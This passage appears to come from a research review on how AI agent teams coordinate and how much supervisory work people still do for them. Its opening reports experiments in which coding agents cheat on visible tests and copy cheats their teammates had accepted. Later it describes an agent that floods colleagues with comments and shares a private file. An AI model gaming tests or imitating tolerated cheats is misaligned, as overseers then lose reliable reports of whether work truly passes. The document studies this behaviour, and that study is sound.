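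Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of code that teammates had submitted in earlier rounds, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

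Agents in these results may have learned from the record that the team allowed cheating, or just how to do it. Both probably played a part. When Vaid showed agents the same code but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent, so approval mattered, as it would with a norm. But 68 percent is still high, and in another experiment about a third of agents copied a cheat even though a reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats.

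When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20 percent of the agents who saw both cheated. The same warning left the figure at 82 percent when the system had already accepted the cheat. New employees may likewise take more notice of what managers tolerate than of what colleagues disapprove of.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Shared training can therefore protect a team of copies if they all resist a temptation, but it leaves nobody to object if they all give in.

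The shared record in these experiments is the kind of artifact that helps agents coordinate, like the binder of bug forms at S4000. Agents learned from it what their teammates had done, and they also took it as a guide to what was permitted. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record altogether might help further, and Vaid suggests this as a future experiment.

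### What memory between jobs could add

Agents can know one another the way long-standing colleagues do only if something stores that knowledge between jobs. Unlike human memory, a stored file is easy for developers to copy, so an agent that joins a team today could read what the team learned from its last hundred jobs.

The most useful things to store depend on whether the agents are copies of one model. Copies have the same skills, so a record of each one's skills would be pointless, but notes on the project and on agreed ways of working could save them time. In a team of different models, a record of each one's successes could serve as transactive memory. The success rates that Amayuelas and colleagues gave their kitchen planner helped it in a similar way.

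A record can also mislead if it leaves out the reasons for what it describes. In ParallACT, for example, agents overwrote more of one another's edits when they could see them. Notes for later jobs should therefore explain why the team made a decision and for whom.

One of Vaid's experiments measured how much of a habit survives in notes. Agents first solved a problem while shown a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty. The next problem came with an empty record. When the original agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the bad habit disappeared in the hand-over, and good habits might disappear just as easily if agents don't write them down.

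Cheating faded in one setting, networks of 256 agents where no code carried an "accepted" label. A planted cheater led 30 percent of agents to cheat on one problem within a few rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on the next problem cheated. This was a single hand-over between two problems, and Vaid considers it an open question whether a cheat that enters a team's long-term memory would do lasting damage.

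More memory can also make agents slower to adapt. In Minegishi and colleagues' naming games, agents that remembered twice as many labels needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many interactions to agree, because each new label replaced a smaller share of what they already held. An agent with a long record of another team's habits may be slow to drop them for the same reason. In real projects, unlike in the naming games, someone can tell the agent what the new team does, such as writing dates with the year first.

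## The coordination that people still do for agents

Telling an agent how a team writes its dates takes a few seconds, but someone first has to notice that the agent needs to be told. CSCW researchers have long held that technology can support this kind of work or move it elsewhere, but cannot abolish it. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss (1999) argue that when work seems to disappear with technical help, it has moved, sometimes to the machine and just as often to other workers.

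Nursing leaders in one American health system said they had passed more of the coordination to ward clerks because new information technology had cut into the time nurses spent with patients.

The work can move to a machine, so the claim does not imply that people must keep doing it. Finding out how much of it people still do for agents therefore requires observation, and this kind of work is easy to miss.

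### How work drops out of sight

According to Star and Strauss, no work is visible or invisible in itself. People recognise it by indicators such as straining muscles or a finished product, and the indicators depend on the setting. In one convent, bedridden elderly nuns said prayers requested by outsiders. The other nuns could see this work because the waiting list for prayers shrank, but elsewhere the same women might have seemed idle.

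People can overlook work because they don't notice the worker. One employer turned down the heating when leaving the house, although the maid was still inside. In other cases, everyone sees the workers but takes their work for granted. Secretaries who chat with one another may be smoothing relations between their bosses, but a consultant looking for savings may see only chatting. When managers rely on figures collected far away, they can overlook both the workers and the work.

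People also hide their own preparation. Star (2010), in *Dies ist kein Grenzobjekt*, recalls reading the laboratory notebook of David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century physiologist. Its pages were stained with blood, and the handwriting ran off the edge where Ferrier had apparently been chasing a monkey, but the report of the experiment mentioned none of this.

Accounts of agent teams similarly leave out human work. The $20,000 cost of Carlini's compiler was for the agents' sessions, and OpenAI's 88 hours began when the first agents started. Neither figure includes the time Carlini spent redesigning the tests or the time OpenAI's staff spent sorting and redirecting groups of agents.

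### What nurses gained and lost by being seen

Hospitals used to routinely discard nursing records after patients went home. In a project based at the University of Iowa, more than 300 nurses and nursing researchers helped classify everything nurses do. Star and Strauss explain that the participants wanted nursing to appear in medical records, support research and be recognized as a profession.

Making nurses' work visible also had drawbacks. A detailed list of tasks can bring more surveillance and paperwork, and can take away experienced nurses' discretion. A hospital can reasonably record that a nurse sat with a dying patient, but prescribing what the nurse should say would be harder to justify. The nurses therefore described some of their work vaguely on purpose. The first two editions of the classification also omitted administrative care, which made that work easier to overlook than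 before, because readers are likely to assume that nothing is missing from a list that looks complete.

*A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that opened with Star and Strauss's article, concludes that making work visible is neither good nor bad in itself. If a company logged every instruction and correction its staff gave to agents, it would learn how much work supervision takes, but it could also use the log to rank the staff.

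### Explaining the job to a chatbot

Early evidence of this work comes from *GenAI and me* (Boulus-Rødje, Cranefield and colleagues, 2024), in which four senior academics in Denmark and New Zealand studied their own use of chatbots. From August to November 2023, they kept notes and met every two weeks to compare them. They describe five stages: playing around, infatuation, commitment, frustration, and a readjustment in which they accepted the chatbot's limits.

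One academic asked ChatGPT in Danish to summarise a Danish document and got a summary in English. When the academic complained, the chatbot apologised and switched to Danish, but the summary was too short. Asking for a deeper analysis of one chapter did not help much, so the academic began asking for one subsection at a time. On another occasion, the chatbot removed important details from a text it was supposed to proofread. The academics felt they had become the chatbot's secretary, checking facts and rewording requests.

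Later models may avoid many of these mistakes. The academics' way of dividing the work is of more lasting interest, because they chose small parts partly to see what the chatbot was leaving out. Co-Coder instead divided software to save time and reduce communication among agents. A division that suits the agents may leave a person with parts too large to check.

The study is limited because four people interested in their relationship with AI wrote about their own feelings, and there was no comparison group doing the same tasks without a chatbot. They also counted monitoring and correcting output as articulation work, which is a broader definition than fitting together the work of several people.

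Some of this explaining may be worth keeping. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, distinguishes mundane articulation, which only makes the output suit the person and situation, from productive articulation, which also develops the person's idea of the task. A researcher who has to tell the system repeatedly that "article" means an academic article is doing mundane articulation and gains nothing from it. Explaining a problem to a colleague can be productive, since the person explaining may solve it before the colleague replies.

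The tedious and useful parts of this work are hard to separate in practice. Telling a system how much you already know about a subject is tedious, but it can also reveal a gap in your reasoning. A system also can't infer all the context it needs from a stored job title. Larsen-Ledet imagines a quality inspector who also chairs the employee welfare committee and asks for an email summarising complaints about test equipment. The right email depends on which role the inspector is acting in and who will read it.

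This is a conceptual paper without participants, so it does not estimate how much explaining is mundane. It does suggest that a system that asked for no explanation could make people's work worse, because explaining sometimes helps them work out what they want.

### An agent joins the team chat

In *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 members of a remote software organisation in early 2023. Many hoped that AI would help with their own tasks and also coordinate their teams by aligning projects, tracking progress and easing friction. When the researchers interviewed ten of the members again in 2025, they were using AI mainly to speed up their own coding, writing and documentation, and the old problems with communication and accountability remained.

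Google has since tried something closer to what those workers imagined. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, which joined the chats, documents and bug lists of more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It could schedule meetings, file bugs, summarise discussions and message people, often without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, choosing people with both good and bad opinions of it. The interviewers had not helped build the agent, but its developers co-authored the paper.

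The agent did take over some coordination. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had been lost in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it. In a channel of 1,500 people, the agent persuaded two users who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread, and one participant called it a "lifesaver".

The agent also created new work. In one team, it mistook differences between successive versions of documents for contradictions and left many comments on them. Developers arrived the next day to notifications that "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When it proposed a meeting that neither person wanted, one of them had to turn down a colleague. People also stopped answering some requests for help because the agent had replied and they assumed someone was dealing with the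 problem.

The agent made many of these mistakes because it lacked the kind of knowledge the Underground staff used, such as which document was current or what a colleague was trying to do. Giving it more information would not always help. It once posted a link to an unfinished poster because the file was in the team's folder, though the person making the poster did not want anyone to see it yet. The developers kept the agent's private conversations out of the context it used with the group, but one participant found that this made it less useful, since a good program manager acts on what people say in confidence without repeating it.

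An agent that coordinates people has to see their work, which raises the nurses' problem again. Some participants felt watched, and some moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to places the agent could not see. The more people do this, the less information the agent has about the work it is supposed to coordinate.

These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does or whether the agent saved more time than it took up. Four of the 17 participants had used the agent for only a week.

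### Keeping a long project usable

Coordination also has to last across sessions. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, one researcher developed two papers from the same record, one with Claude Opus 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The record contained 843 turns of conversation in which a founder without technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant.

Both papers concluded that the main problem was keeping information usable, which takes more than remembering it. The paper written with Claude called this effort "continuity labour", which includes documenting decisions, maintaining constraints and resuming work after a break. The paper written with ChatGPT pointed out that stored information may be out of date, and that the assistant may never have seen some of what happened. The founder once returned after about 50 days without the expected trouble, but had difficulties at other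 times without such a long gap. A longer memory would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The researcher also had to supervise the analysis. Claude first divided the record into episodes of continuity work, and the researcher objected that this cut through the process. Claude then found that 68 of the 128 points where a decision became fixed fell outside its episodes, and abandoned the division. The researcher also dropped a third paper, begun with Gemini, because Gemini undercounted the record and a restart did not establish that Gemini had used the whole record.

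The evidence comes from one app project and one researcher, who both took part in the work and analysed it, but it suggests why continuity labour is hard to time. Claude's analysis sorted 351 of the turns by area of work, and 59 percent involved two or more areas. For example, a founder who restates a design rule while asking for a new feature maintains and advances the project in the same message.

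### How many agents one person can supervise

The time that people spend on agents limits how many they can use. Suppose each task takes h minutes of a person's attention, for writing the brief and checking the result, and the agent works alone for w minutes in between. One person can then keep at most

n = (w + h) / h

agents busy. If h is 10 and w is 60, the limit is seven agents, and the person completes six tasks an hour. If a faster model halves w to 30, the limit drops to four agents, but the person still completes six tasks an hour, because each one takes 10 minutes of attention. Once a person is fully occupied, only a reduction in h increases the output.

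Parallel work can also increase h. If the person spends one minute checking whether each pair of results fits together, seven agents with a w of 60 add 21 minutes of checking to every round, and the person can keep up with only five agents. An orchestrator that checked the pairs reliably would bring the limit back to seven.

These numbers are invented, and real tasks vary in length and interrupt people at bad moments. Finding real values for h would require time records. The field studies of chatbots and Team Agent rely on notes and interviews, which show what people do for agents better than how long it takes. Records of screen time would measure duration better but miss work done away from the screen, such as working out a brief on the way to the office.

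### What better orchestrators could take over

Some of this work has already shifted from people to agents. Cursor's planners and Anthropic's lead agents divide jobs and brief other agents, so people no longer coordinate individual tasks. But people still have to manage the agents that do, as Lin did by writing the planners' instructions and redesigning the system when it failed.

There is less evidence that coordination among people has shifted. Xiao and colleagues cite a large study by Hoffmann and others of open-source projects, in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, moved people's effort away from project management and toward coding. The projects may have needed less management, other people may have taken it on, or nobody may have done it.

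When several agents run at once, the person in charge still has to write the first brief. Better orchestrators could do much of the mundane part of that writing by reading the company's templates and past decisions. They could also help with the productive part by asking good questions, but only the person can decide what to ask for.

Conflicts between principals are harder to hand over to agents because resolving them takes more than skill. One of Team Agent's users compared it to an intern with nine people giving it instructions. A capable orchestrator may find a solution that satisfies two requests if they are compatible, as in ParallACT, but otherwise it needs a rule or a person with authority to decide which comes first. Managers could write such rules in advance, which would spare them many small decisions but leave them responsible for the rules.

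Orchestrators can already run tests on the combined result, and stronger ones will probably catch more faults. People still have reason to check important results, because the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident and different models make some of the same errors. They could check less often if records showed that the orchestrator's judgments were reliable on similar work. Some of Team Agent's users wanted it to earn independence this way, starting with small tasks, as a new employee would.

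Keeping track of the project's state seems the easiest part to hand over to agents when all the work happens in files they can read. It is harder when a customer changes their mind in conversation, because somebody has to tell the agents.

A company could test how much coordination a better orchestrator takes over from people by giving some teams a weaker orchestrator and similar teams a stronger one, then comparing the total hours people spend on each project. With totals, no one would have to decide which messages count as coordination. The totals should include time spent by colleagues who never asked for the agent's help, such as the developers who spent a morning dealing with its comments.
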